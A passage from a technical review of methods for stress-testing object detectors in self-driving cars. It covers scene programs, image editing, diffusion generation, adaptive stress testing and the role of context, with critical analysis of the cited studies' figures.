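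In one situation, where a car stuck out from a traffic island, SqueezeDet failed on 34.7 per cent of the original images. It failed on 87.2 per cent when the car was of one particular model and within 8.84 metres of the camera, but on 10.6 per cent when the car was more than about 11 metres away. Most people would expect distance to have the opposite effect. In the situation where one car hid another at a junction, the best rule raised the failure rate only from 27.7 to 44.9 per cent. These failure rates make the approach look somewhat better than it is, because Kim and colleagues report the best of four methods for each situation and chose it by its result on the new images.

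The labels also combine misses with false alarms, because an image counted as correct if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.8. If a detector finds three of four cars and raises no false alarms, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.86, so the image is labeled correct despite the missed car. Testers interested in misses could label by recall instead.

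Kim and colleagues kept the camera in one place for each situation, so a rule may not hold on another street. They also found that the game sometimes added pedestrians that were not in the program, and SqueezeDet often mistook these for cars. They planned to use simulators that gave them more control, such as CARLA, an open driving simulator.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) extended Scenic to moving scenes, such as a badly parked car that pulls out as the test car approaches, and connected it to software that searches for failures. In other work, they applied it to Apollo, a complete driving system, in simulation and on a test track.

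### Inserting an object and checking the others

Editing a real image avoids most of the artificial sensor data. In metamorphic testing, engineers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. They then compare the outputs before and after the change, so they don't need ground truth for either image.

Wang and Su (2019) applied this to detectors in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*. Their tool, MetaOD, pastes an additional object into a photograph without covering any of the objects already detected. Let D(x) be the detector's output for the original image x, and D(x′) its output for the edited image x′. The test is whether

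D(x′) without the new object = D(x).

The boxes may shift slightly if they still overlap enough to match. MetaOD takes the new objects from other photographs and discards the smallest 90 per cent, which are often fragments. It then picks one similar to an object of the same class in the scene and resizes it to match that object, but does not rotate or blur it.

Wang and Su tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four public detectors. Pasting an object into a photograph changed the detections of other objects in 38,345 of 292,206 edited images (13 per cent). In a preliminary trial with 14,850 images per placement method, pasting the object close to an existing one caused 2,529 failures, while pasting it in a random place caused 1,454. The main test used ordinary photographs of all kinds, so these rates do not apply to driving. When Wang and Su checked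 failures by hand, they found missed objects and false detections, but no wrong labels or badly sized boxes.

They also retrained one detector on street scenes. Adding 900 edited images that had caused failures raised its mAP from 9.3 to 10.5, while adding 900 edited images that weren't selected for causing failures lowered it to 8.6. The evaluation set had only 100 images, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence.

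This method compares the detector's output after the edit with its output before the edit, which may itself be wrong. If the detector misses the pedestrian behind the van both times, the test finds no fault. If it reports a nonexistent pedestrian before the edit but not after, the test records a failure even though the second output is correct.

MetaOD also never places a new object over an existing one, so it would not paste the van in front of the pedestrian. Wang and Su left the new object out of the scoring because an unnatural paste could affect its detection. If the detector finds the pedestrian in a recorded scene, an engineer could still use MetaOD to add a parked car next to the van and check that the detector still reports her.

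### Changing the image and the ground truth together

In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) start from images labelled by people and edit each image and its labels together, so the detector can also be tested on objects they add. Fuzzing means feeding software many altered inputs to provoke errors. "Semantic" means that the edit changes what is in the scene, for instance by adding a car.

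Their tool cuts a car or pedestrian out of one labelled photograph and pastes it at the same pixel position in another. To keep the perspective right, the two photographs must have their vanishing points in the same quarter of the image. The lower left corner of the object's bounding box must be on the road, and the object's median brightness must be within about 2 per cent of that of the area it covers. The tool copies the object's labels to the same pixels, so the correct labels for the new image are known from the edit. It can also recolour a car, which leaves the labels unchanged.

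Woodlief and colleagues made 150,000 edited images from the Cityscapes street photographs and used them to test five leading segmentation systems, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They counted a failure when an edit lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels by at least 1 percentage point. Of the 1,210 failures, 877 came from added cars, 280 from added people and 53 from new colours. In one, pasting a pedestrian in front of a bus caused a system to label the bus as a train.

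Many of the apparent failures came from bad edits, such as a car at the wrong scale or with no shadow. The three researchers inspected every image with a drop of 5 points or more and a tenth of those with smaller drops, and rejected an image if any of them found it unrealistic. They rejected 11 to 43 per cent of the inspected images with drops of 1 to 5 points, depending on the system. For drops of 5 to 10 points, they rejected 47 to 75 per cent for four systems and none for the fifth. Larger drops were therefore often less trustworthy, and a team using this method needs time to check images manually.

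The 1-point limit also hides the errors that matter most here. A Cityscapes image is 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so a pedestrian 200 pixels tall and 70 wide fills less than 0.7 per cent of it, and a system could miss her completely without the test recording a failure.

A detector test would score objects instead, but it needs a rule for objects that the pasted one covers. If the pedestrian originally filled 4,000 labelled pixels and the pasted van covers 2,000 of them, she should stay in the ground truth because half of her originally visible area remains. If the van covers all 4,000, she should be removed. An engineer also has to decide whether the pedestrian's box should enclose only the visible part or her whole body, and apply the same rule to every image.

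Removing an object is harder, because something has to fill the gap. Woodlief and colleagues tried removing a car by inpainting, in which a neural network fills a region to match its surroundings. The car disappeared, but visible distortions remained, and nobody knew the correct labels for the filled area.

### Knowing what a generator has drawn

Inpainting has improved since then, mainly through diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. *AutoMT* (2025), a tool for testing whole driving systems, uses a diffusion model to add or replace objects, then a video model to turn the edited image into a sequence of frames. Diffusion models can match light and shadow better than simple pasting, but they may draw something other than the object the engineer requested, which pasting avoids.

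The safest way to check generated images is to have a person look at them. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tests detectors that search for any class an engineer names in words. The researchers asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and had an image generator put them on the road. Sometimes the generator drew no object, only changed the background slightly, or removed an object that was already there. The researchers found and discarded these images by hand.

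Checking a larger set by hand takes a lot of work. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) kept an edited image only if a detector, YOLOv8x, found the requested object in the edited region, and allowed up to three attempts. This left 97,722 images. The researchers chose YOLOv8x by comparing several detectors with human judgments on 1,000 images. One candidate, GroundingDINO, was right 96 per cent of the time when it reported an object, but found only 39 per cent of the objects that people had confirmed.

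Using a detector to filter generated images is circular when the images are meant to test what detectors miss. Suppose a generator draws 900 good objects and the detector finds 810 of them. The filter discards the other 90, which may include the most useful test cases. The same detector would then score 100 per cent on the remaining images, instead of 90 per cent on all 900 objects, and similar detectors would also look better than they are. A person should at least review the rejected images.

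Another approach lets the engineer specify exactly where the generated object should go. *MObI* (2025) edits camera images and LiDAR data together, placing the new object in a three-dimensional box that the engineer specifies. That box then serves as the object's ground truth. To test the method, the researchers replaced 372 objects in nuScenes with generated versions of the same objects, based on views from other moments. They then ran BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data and that had not been trained on the generated objects.

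BEVFusion gave the generated objects it detected modestly lower confidence scores than the originals, and its boxes for untouched objects hardly changed. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025), a longer account of the same work, attributes the lower scores to a small remaining difference between generated and real data. Even a slightly lower score could matter in a stress test, because it can push a half-hidden pedestrian below the car's confidence threshold. The comparison covers only detected objects, so it doesn't show how many BEVFusion missed.

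*VERIA* (2026) adds two checks after generation. A vision-language model first describes a specific kind of object and gives its real dimensions, for example from a manufacturer's specifications. One check then compares the generated image with the description, and the other rejects objects with an implausible three-dimensional shape. The method was built to produce training data, but for testing, a size check has the advantage of not depending on whether a detector finds the object. The comparison with the description may still reject objects that are hard to recognise.

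Replacing an object with a copy of itself, as in *MObI*, is also a useful control for the pedestrian behind the van. Engineers could first replace the pedestrian with a generated copy in full view, and then generate the van in front of the copy. If the detector misses the copy in full view, the editing is probably at fault. If it misses the copy only when the van is in front, engineers should also generate the van beside the copy, because flaws in the generated van might cause the detector to miss the copy even when the van doesn't hide it.

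## Searching automatically for scenes that make a detector fail

Engineers can render all 180 combinations in the example of the pedestrian behind the van, but they can't render every possible position, coat colour and pattern of rain, so they have to choose which scenes to build. An automatic search uses the detector's results on earlier scenes to choose later ones, so that more runs go to scenes on which the detector nearly fails.

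### The search loop

Most searches repeat four steps:

1. Software chooses the scene's parameters, such as the pedestrian's distance from the car.
2. It renders the scene and runs the detector.
3. It scores how close the detector came to failing.
4. It uses the scores so far to choose the next parameters.

A simple score is the detector's confidence in the best box that matches the pedestrian. Suppose the car ignores boxes with confidence below 0.6, and engineers are testing the earlier claim about pedestrians within 40 metres who are at least half visible. The search may hide up to half of the pedestrian's body. Four rounds might go like this, with invented numbers.

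| Round | Body hidden | Distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20 m | 0.88 |
| 2 | 30% | 30 m | 0.84 |
| 3 | 45% | 20 m | 0.71 |
| 4 | 50% | 30 m | 0.58 |

If the software recorded only hits and misses, rounds 1, 2 and 3 would look the same. The confidence scores show that hiding more of the pedestrian has a greater effect than moving her farther away, so the software hides her as much as the limit allows, and the detector misses her in round 4.

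Random sampling skips the last step of the loop and ignores the scores. If 1 in 500 of the allowed scenes causes a miss, finding one takes 500 runs on average, and there is about a one in seven chance that 1,000 runs will find none. But unlike a targeted search, random sampling gives a fair estimate of the miss rate for the distribution the software draws from.

Optimisation uses the detector's confidence scores on earlier scenes to choose new ones. An evolutionary search keeps the scenes with the lowest confidence, combines their parameters and changes some at random. It needs only the detector's output. A gradient search calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the confidence. It usually takes far fewer runs, but it requires access to the detector's internals and a scene generator that allows the same calculation. Either kind of search can get stuck on the first weakness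 it finds and miss the others. Engineers can also combine a search with a scene program, as Fremont and colleagues did with Scenic.

Reinforcement learning is well suited to finding failures that build up over time. A LiDAR that scans 20 times a second makes 400 scans in a 20-second scene. Even with only three possible disturbances per scan, there are more than 10¹⁹⁰ sequences, too many to test them all. A reinforcement learning agent chooses disturbances one at a time and learns which early choices lead to failures later.

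### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely way a system can fail. Researchers introduced it in 2015 for software that prevents collisions between aircraft. In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues adapted it to LiDAR perception in bad weather.

At each time step, their agent picks a seed for a random number generator. The seed determines a disturbance, for example which LiDAR points the rain removes. A simulator applies the disturbance to a recorded scan, runs the perception software and returns the probability p(a) of disturbance a. The agent needs no knowledge of how the software works. Its reward at each step is

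- 0 if the system has failed,
- log p(a) if the run continues,
- −α, a large penalty, if the run ends without a failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) = log [p(a₁) × p(a₂)]. If the disturbances are independent, this product is the probability of the whole sequence, so the failing run with the highest total is the most probable failing run. The next table compares three invented runs, with α set to 1,000.

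| Probabilities of the disturbances | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then 0.1 | Failure | −4.6 |
| 0.001 | Failure | −6.9 |
| 0.5, then 0.5 | No failure | −1,001.4 |

The run with two moderately unlikely disturbances scores highest, because 0.1 × 0.1 is more than 0.001. The penalty has to be large, because if α were 1, the harmless run would total −2.4 and the agent would learn to avoid failures.

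Delecki and colleagues first demonstrated the method on a single car making a left turn. Each LiDAR point on the car could disappear independently with probability θ = 0.1. If n of its m points disappear, the probability of that particular pattern is

p(a) = θⁿ (1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ⁿ.

Each additional missing point makes a failure 9 times less probable, so the most likely failure is the one that removes the fewest points. The agent began by removing points at every time step. It eventually found that removing 15 points from the front of the car, in a single scan, turned the detected heading by almost 180 degrees, and the software then predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. The comparison method, Iterative Salience Occlusion, removes the points the detector relies on most. It removed 112 points over the whole sequence, and the detector never found the car. Under this probability model, the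 15-point failure is 9⁹⁷ times as probable.

### Simulated rain in 123 scenes

In their main experiment, Delecki and colleagues added simulated rain to the 123 clear-weather scenes in the nuScenes validation set. They used LISA, a program that removes, shifts and reflects LiDAR points according to the physics of light scattering. The system they tested combined the PointPillars detector with a tracker and a prediction module, all now several years old. They counted a failure if the system lost track of a vehicle, placed it more than 2 metres from its true position, or was more than 15 metres off about its final position in all five of its most confident predictions. They did not count errors that also occurred without rain.

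The agent and random sampling each had up to 2,000 iterations per scene and used the same rain model. Heavy rain was 20 to 40 millimetres an hour, and lighter rain was 5 to 15.

| Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the affected vehicle | Points moved or removed in the whole scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.041% | 4.1% |
| Random sampling, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.047% | 3.9% |
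| Adaptive stress testing, lighter rain | 31.7% | 0.027% | 4.0% |
| Random sampling, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.031% | 3.5% |
| Attack | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% |

In heavy rain, the search found failures in about twice as many scenes as random sampling did. A scene counts as a failure if the system fails in even one of many attempts, so neither method's result is a failure rate for driving in rain. If the system failed in only 1 of 1,000 random runs of a scene, 2,000 runs would still have about an 86 per cent chance of including a failure.

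All the failures in the table were tracking failures. Poor or missing boxes caused them, so they are relevant to detection, but the experiment did not count missed boxes directly. When Delecki and colleagues counted only prediction failures in the lighter rain, the search found them in 29.3 per cent of scenes, random sampling in 21.9 per cent and the attack in none. In one of these scenes, a car drove straight ahead from a traffic light, but the disturbed scans made it appear to turn into the test car's lane, which might have made a self-driving car brake hard for no reason.

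The attack caused failures in the most scenes, but it also removed more of the affected vehicle's LiDAR points than rain did, though how many more is uncertain. The reported figure for rain is 0.04 per cent. At that rate, a vehicle with 500 points would lose one point in every five scans, which seems too few to make a tracker lose the vehicle. Rain also shifts points and adds false reflections, which may explain the failures. Alternatively, the column may mix fractions with percentages, in which case rain removed about 4 per cent of the vehicle's points, half as many as the attack.

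### Realism as a term in the search

The attack doesn't account for how likely a disturbance is, so it can remove exactly the points that the detector needs, whether or not any weather would do so. Delecki and colleagues consider its disturbances unlikely in the real world. With the log-probability in the reward, the search finds fewer failures, but rain is more likely to cause them. For an engineer who wants to know whether the car can drive in rain, these failures are more useful than the larger number the attack finds.

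This term made only the rain realistic. The layouts were realistic because they came from recordings, and the search could not change them. Engineers could let the search change layouts too by giving each one a probability. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of the vans stand parallel to the kerb and 10 per cent at an angle, so turning the van divides the probability by 9. Under the model with θ = 0.1, removing one more LiDAR point also divides it by 9. The search would therefore turn the van only if that let it remove at least two fewer points. Few engineers would choose this trade-off deliberately, but it follows from the two probability models. They should check such trade-offs before they trust a result described as the "most likely" failure.

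A search can also have a fixed limit on what it may change. *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2020) used gradients to change an object's appearance until YOLOv3, a popular detector at the time, failed. Its generator described the appearance of each part of an object with a vector of numbers. Without a limit, the search often drifted to vectors that made the generator produce unrealistic images, which also fooled the detector.

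They therefore allowed only weighted averages of the vectors of real objects from the same class, with weights that are positive and add up to 1. The new appearance of part k is

V_k = w₁V_k¹ + w₂V_k² + … + w_nV_kⁿ,

where V_k¹ to V_kⁿ come from n real objects. The search can mix a brown cow with a white one but cannot go beyond the range of the examples. On 37,000 images of everyday scenes, changing one object in each image lowered the detector's mAP from 81.2 to 62.4. Three people then judged each of 250 edited objects. By majority vote, the original label was still correct for 93 per cent of them, compared with 99 per cent of unedited objects. They also rated the edited objects as much less typical, so the search seems to have produced mostly valid but unusual cases.

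The limit worked less well on BDD100K, a dataset of American street scenes. The dataset has only ten classes, which are easy to tell apart, so making the detector confuse them took large and unrealistic changes. Searching for missed objects instead of wrong labels gave more realistic images, and misses are usually testers' main concern.

### Searching over an object's attributes

To learn which kinds of object a detector misses, engineers can search over attributes such as colour, size and viewing angle. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) looks for combinations of these attributes on which a detector fails consistently. The software cuts a car out of a photograph, uses generative models to recolour and rotate it, resizes it and places it on a plain or generated background. It then tries the combinations by brute force.

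Trying every combination is feasible because the software can reuse each generated car at different sizes and on different backgrounds. For example, 5 car types, 8 colours, 19 angles, 5 sizes and 11 plain backgrounds, with 16 random versions of each combination, make 668,800 images. Resizing a car and changing a plain background need no generative model, so the software has to generate only 12,160 rotated cars. At the reported 21 seconds each, this takes about three days on one processor. Each additional attribute that needs a generative model multiplies this time.

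Boreiko and colleagues tested several detectors trained on everyday photographs. The table gives the share of images in which each detector did not label the car as a car.

| Car and background | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car of any colour on grey, reduced to a sixth, turned 50° | 70% | 50% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Yellow sports car on grey, half size, not turned | 94% | 31% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
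| Pink smart car on any background, half size, turned 90° | 100% | 100% | 55% | 19% | 38% |
| Average over all combinations | 59% | 30% | 17% | 27% | 7% |

Most of these errors were wrong labels. Faster R-CNN labelled the small sports car as an airplane in every image. The usual matching rule counts this as a miss and a false positive, but how a planner would respond to the wrong label depends on the rest of the software.

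Small changes often removed an error. On a generated foggy beach, FCOS labelled a purple SUV as a bus in all 16 images, but it labelled a larger version of the same SUV as a car in 13 of 16. On a foggy street, it labelled a purple coupé as a suitcase at one angle, but as a car when the coupé was turned by 10 degrees. A moving car would pass through that angle quickly, so such an error may last only a few frames, whereas an error that depends on colour would last as long as the car is in view.

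Testing 16 versions of each scene reduces the effect of chance. If the true error rate for a combination were 50 per cent, a detector would fail on all 16 images only about once in 65,000 tries. However, repetition does not rule out a flaw that all the generated images share. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generator cannot be at fault, because the errors occur mainly in one detector while others recognise the car. This is reasonable evidence that the images show recognisable cars, but detectors may also react differently to the same artificial texture. Boreiko and colleagues chose the examples in their table because other detectors did better on them, so the table cannot show how often errors are specific to one detector.

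SCROD places one object in the middle of the image, so it cannot put a pedestrian behind a van. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) extends it to several cars and reports that SCROD's background generator sometimes put cars on trees or on the sea. The paper's software, BEV2EGO, places the cars on a map of a road, calculates how they would appear to a camera and then generates surroundings that keep the road where the map shows it.

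They randomly sampled 1,200 scenes with two cars, with the second car always close to the first, and made nine images of each scene. For each image, they recorded the detector's highest confidence in a correctly placed "car" box. A scene's score is 1 minus the median of its nine values, so higher scores are worse. Because the score uses the median, a scene can have four complete misses in nine images and still get a good score.

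| | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5n | YOLOv8n | YOLOv5x6 | RT-DETR-l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP on everyday photographs (higher is better) | 46.7 | 27.5 | 36.6 | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| Failure score on the generated scenes (lower is better) | 11.2 | 49.5 | 43.2 | 31.5 | 17.6 |

YOLOv5x6 had the best mAP but did much worse on the generated scenes than Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR-l. The authors conclude that average scores are not enough to choose a detector. Some of the difference may come from the failure score, because it uses confidence directly and some detectors give lower confidence than others to objects they find. Counting misses at each detector's operating threshold would compare them more fairly.

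Concealment had a strong effect in some scenes. When slightly more of a blue car was hidden behind a red one, YOLOv5n's confidence fell from 32 per cent to zero. To check this effect on real images, Boreiko and colleagues cut cars out of photographs and slid one in front of another in 600 frames. The results on these frames and on the generated scenes had an average rank correlation of 0.91. This correlation supports the order of the results, for instance that more concealment makes detection worse, but not the size of the failure scores. The check covers only cars seen from the side and doesn't test the other attributes.

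### Searching with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps, and a search can alter the image at each step to make a detector more likely to fail. *AUTHENTICATION* (Zarei, Jutras and colleagues, 2025) kept a photographed vehicle unchanged and generated new surroundings for it. At each step, the software calculated what small change in the noise would increase the error of the detector, Faster R-CNN, and made that change. Because the vehicle's pixels do not change, its ground-truth box stays correct.

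The detector missed the vehicle, mislabelled it or reported an object that wasn't there in 6.58 per cent of the generated images. The paper does not make clear how many images this percentage covers. It matches 5 out of 76, and the paper's comparison of image similarity uses 76 car images. If that is the basis, the Wilson interval runs from about 3 to 14 per cent. However, a later analysis uses 81 car images with failures, including 46 with missed detections, so the researchers must have generated many more than 76. They report no failure rate for surroundings generated without the search, so the results do not show how much the search helped.

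Zarei and colleagues found that the images that made the detector fail did not differ significantly from the others in how closely they resembled the original photograph. This is weak evidence of realism, since a convincing snowy road and a badly drawn one may be equally unlike the original. Other checks were more informative. The detector still failed when the researchers changed the car's colour or the season, and when they turned an image into a short video. Low contrast, fog and autumn leaves were common in the images that caused failures, so engineers could test these conditions with real photographs.

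The researchers also had GPT-4o explain the failures using maps of the image regions that influenced the detector. These explanations were unreliable. For car images without a failure, GPT-4o still described one in 83 per cent of its judgments. An engineer who relied on the explanations would spend much of their time investigating failures that had not happened.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that can change the whole image. The tool, HyNeA, first generates a street scene in which the detector YOLOv8 finds a chosen class of object. It then adjusts a small network attached to the image generator to minimise the sum of two quantities: the difference between the new and original images, and the distance of the detector's output from a chosen wrong output.

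HyNeA and GIFTbench, an evolutionary search that uses the same image generator, were each used to make 50 driving scenes. HyNeA changed the predicted class of all the detections it examined, and GIFTbench changed 72 per cent. HyNeA needed about 6 runs of the detector per scene and GIFTbench needed 232, but HyNeA was only about one and a half times as fast, at 113 seconds against 175, because calculating gradients through the image generator takes a long time.

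Weissl and colleagues measured how often the detector's output changed, but a change is not always an error. If the search paints over a car, the detector should stop reporting it. The limit on image difference does little to prevent the search from erasing small objects. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, erasing a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall might change each of those pixels by 100 brightness levels. By the measure that HyNeA uses, this is about as large a difference as changing every pixel in the image by 6 levels, which people would hardly notice.

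People therefore have to check whether the object is still there. Weissl and colleagues had participants do this, but only for images of animals and other everyday subjects. Participants said the original object was still present in 79 per cent of HyNeA's images and 46 per cent of GIFTbench's. If the driving scenes were similar, about a fifth of HyNeA's apparent failures would not be clear errors by the detector.

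### Objects made by an attacker

Researchers also search for physical objects that fool a detector, such as stickers for a road sign. These tests assume an attacker who makes the object and puts it in view of passing cars. Developers cannot estimate the probability of an attack from ordinary traffic statistics, because the attacker chooses the time and place and may repeat whatever works. They need tests for attacks, but they should report the results separately from those for rare traffic situations.

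*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses "adversarial" for both an altered stop sign and a tree that partly covers one. A tree can grow in front of a sign without an attacker, so it belongs in a test of rare cases. In its example, the paper combines the tree with extreme weather and describes this combination as operation far outside the operational design domain (ODD). A failure under those conditions doesn't contradict a claim about performance within the ODD, but a failure with the same tree in ordinary rain might.

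### How a search can mislead

A search that rewards detector failures also rewards the simulator or image generator faults that cause them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 rendered pedestrians has no legs, and the detector always misses these pedestrians. A random test of 1,000 scenes with one pedestrian each would contain about one of them. A search might find one, make small changes to the scene and return 100 failures that all depend on the missing legs. The drift that Shetty and colleagues observed is a real example. Weissl and colleagues also report that GIFTbench mainly degraded its driving images until the detector could no longer work reliably.

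A control run helps separate these causes. The tool in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) runs each scenario first without disturbing perception, then again with fog, rain or darkness. If the system fails in the undisturbed run, the weather is not the cause. But a control run without fog cannot show whether the simulator draws fog badly, so engineers still have to inspect the failing images. They should also inspect some passing images to learn whether badly drawn fog is more common among the failures.

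A search can also find the same failure many times. If 400 of 500 misses involve a dark coat beside a dark van, the engineers have one important finding and perhaps a few others. Many tools therefore reward variety. The multi-agent tool keeps an archive of scenarios and outcomes and returns to promising areas it has explored little. *MoDitector* (2025) compares its tool, which searches for failures in a chosen part of a driving system, with several earlier ones. According to the paper, the strongest of these, BehAVExplor, found more kinds of failure because it encourages varied driving behaviour.

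Measures of variety can mislead as well. Weissl and colleagues measured how much each method's images differed from one another in a neural network's features. GIFTbench scored slightly higher than HyNeA on driving scenes, although it damaged many of its images. Random damage makes images differ without revealing new weaknesses. Engineers get a better count of distinct weaknesses by grouping failures by probable cause and checking each group with a controlled change, such as giving the pedestrian a light coat.

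A poor probability model can mislead the search even if every image looks right. Adaptive stress testing assumes that successive disturbances are independent. That may be reasonable for single raindrops, but the spray behind a truck can cover the same pedestrian for several seconds. A model that treats each scan separately would greatly underestimate the probability of such a run of bad scans, so the search would favour other failures. LISA's probabilities also cover only how rain affects a scan, not how often it rains that hard where the car drives.

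Even with a correct model, the most likely single failure may not represent the most common kind of failure. Suppose a car has 100 LiDAR points and each disappears with probability 0.1. The most likely pattern is that no point disappears, which has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular pattern of ten missing points is billions of times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such patterns, and together they have a probability of 13 per cent. A search for the most likely failure may therefore return a pattern with very few missing points, while most failures on the road have more missing points and are spread across many patterns. To estimate how often the detector fails, engineers have to add up the probabilities of all the failing patterns or sample from them.

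## Whether test layouts should follow real traffic

An engineer who lets a search move vans and pedestrians, not just change the rain, has to decide where it may put them. Engineers face the same decision when they write a scene program or edit a photograph. Results from real layouts are easier to apply to the road, but unusual layouts can expose weaknesses that ordinary traffic seldom reveals. Most experiments on the subject concern training data, so they are only partial evidence about test data.

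### How detectors use the surroundings

Layout matters mainly because detectors use context, the information around an object, as well as the object itself. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, distinguishes local context, such as the pixels next to an object, from global context, such as the whole street. Context helps most when an object is small, blurred or partly hidden and so provides little evidence itself. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) gives the example of a detector that is more likely to find a vehicle on a road than on the grass beside it. For the pedestrian behind the van, the useful context might include the kerb, the pavement and the van itself.

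A detector's label for an object can depend on the object's surroundings even if nobody programmed it to. The detector classifies a rectangular region, which usually contains some background, and its features also draw on pixels outside that region. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) took an image of a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra, and changed only the pixels around the cat. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When they also blanked the background inside the box, the label became "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it became "dog".

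"The Elephant in the Room" tested a leading detector of the time by copying an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moving it around. Depending on the elephant's position, the detector found it, missed it or labelled it a chair. Adding the elephant also changed the results for other objects. In some images the detector no longer found a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

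Rosenfeld and colleagues then measured the effect on the original objects in 29 images by sliding a pasted object across each image in small steps. They counted a placement as disruptive if the average overlap between the old and new boxes fell below 0.5. Overall, 20.6 per cent of placements were disruptive. The share was 6.7 per cent among placements that covered at most a fifth of any original object, and 4.5 per cent among those that covered none of them. Most of the disruption therefore came from blocking the view, but some occurred even when the pasted object blocked nothing.

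Part of the effect on detections far from the pasted object may come from the clean-up step that deletes overlapping boxes. Suppose this step normally deletes box B because it overlaps box A, which has a higher confidence score. If a pasted van hides the object in A, A disappears, B remains, and B may cause another box farther away to be deleted. Rosenfeld and colleagues also concede that pasting leaves abrupt edges, which were absent from the detectors' training images. Copying an object to another place in its own photograph also changed the results, so unfamiliar combinations of objects are not the whole explanation.

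More recent detectors still depend on context. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors of different ages and designs on altered everyday photographs. When the background in photographs of a single object was replaced with another natural scene, misses rose by 90 to 227 per cent, depending on the detector, while false positives fell by 33 to 61 per cent. These are relative changes, so a 227 per cent rise would take a miss rate from 10 to 33 per cent. The detectors seem to have proposed fewer usable boxes, rather than proposing them with low confidence. If so, lowering the confidence threshold would recover few of the missed objects.

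Moving an object within its own photograph lowered average precision (AP) much less. On a scale where 1 means no change in AP, the five detectors averaged 0.94 for moved objects, 0.81 for shrunken ones and 0.57 for rotated ones. Rotation also changes what the object looks like, so the rotation score doesn't measure the effect of context alone. It is still relevant to detecting an overturned truck, which from behind looks roughly like an upright truck rotated by 90 degrees.

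The most typical background was not the easiest one. Zlotnikov and colleagues scored how strongly a kind of object o goes with a kind of scene s by normalised pointwise mutual information,

NPMI = ln[p(o, s) / (p(o) p(s))] / −ln p(o, s),

where p(o, s) is the share of images that show both. If 20 per cent of images contain a car, 10 per cent show a street and 8 per cent show a car in a street, the score is 0.55. A score of 0 means that the two occur together no more often than chance would produce, and −1 means that they never do. Detection was best at intermediate scores and worse at both ends, and unedited photographs showed the same pattern. Engineers therefore shouldn't assume that a typical layout is an easy one.

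Neither study used driving scenes, and the evidence from driving is more mixed. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a commercial driver-assistance camera that accepted traffic signs projected onto the leaves of a tree, and a detector that mistook pictures of people on a bus for pedestrians. Evidently, these systems did not need a plausible setting to report an object. But these are single demonstrations of false alarms, and the same systems might still miss more half-hidden pedestrians in strange places than in ordinary ones. Engineers need to measure how much their own detector depends on context, for instance by placing the same half-hidden pedestrian at the kerb and then in the middle of the road.

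### The case for realistic layouts

If a detector uses context, an unusual layout removes evidence it would have on the road. Suppose it finds 80 of 100 half-hidden pedestrians at the kerb, but only 50 when the same pedestrians stand on a roundabout. The lower figure is a poor guide to streets where nearly everyone stands at the kerb, which is a good reason to use realistic layouts for estimating miss rates. The reason is weaker for other purposes, because the difference of 30 measures how much the detector depends on the kerb. That dependence matters because some real pedestrians stand in the road.

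Realistic layouts also focus effort on failures that can occur. If a team can investigate 50 failures a month and 40 of them come from arrangements that no car will meet, only ten are certain to matter. Adaptive stress testing uses a probability term to address the same concern for rain.

However, an odd scene can reveal a fault that also occurs in ordinary ones. Engineers can check for this by making the scene more normal one step at a time. If the detector misses a pedestrian behind a van standing sideways across a zebra crossing, they can first remove the other pedestrians, then move the van off the crossing, then turn it parallel to the kerb. If the detector still misses the pedestrian after the last change, the fault deserves attention, but a miss that disappears after the first change can probably wait.

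Realistic layouts also make it easier to estimate from test results how a detector will perform on the road. When engineers sample layouts from their own fleet's traffic, the sample already has roughly the right proportions of parallel and angled vans, so they don't have to guess how much weight to give each. This advantage is limited to the traffic they sampled, and layouts from the wide streets of Phoenix are less useful for an old town where vans park half on the pavement. A test that also copies the real frequencies will contain too few rare layouts, so even a test with realistic layouts has to include far more of the rare ones than real traffic does.

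### The case for unusual layouts

Real layouts can hide a detector's reliance on context. In recorded traffic, pedestrians and kerbs nearly always appear together, so a good score does not show whether the detector responded to the pedestrian or to the kerb. Suppose 98 per cent of half-hidden pedestrians stand at a kerb. Detector A finds 90 per cent of them wherever they stand, while detector B finds 90 per cent at the kerb and 60 per cent elsewhere. The table gives the expected misses in two tests of 1,000 scenes.

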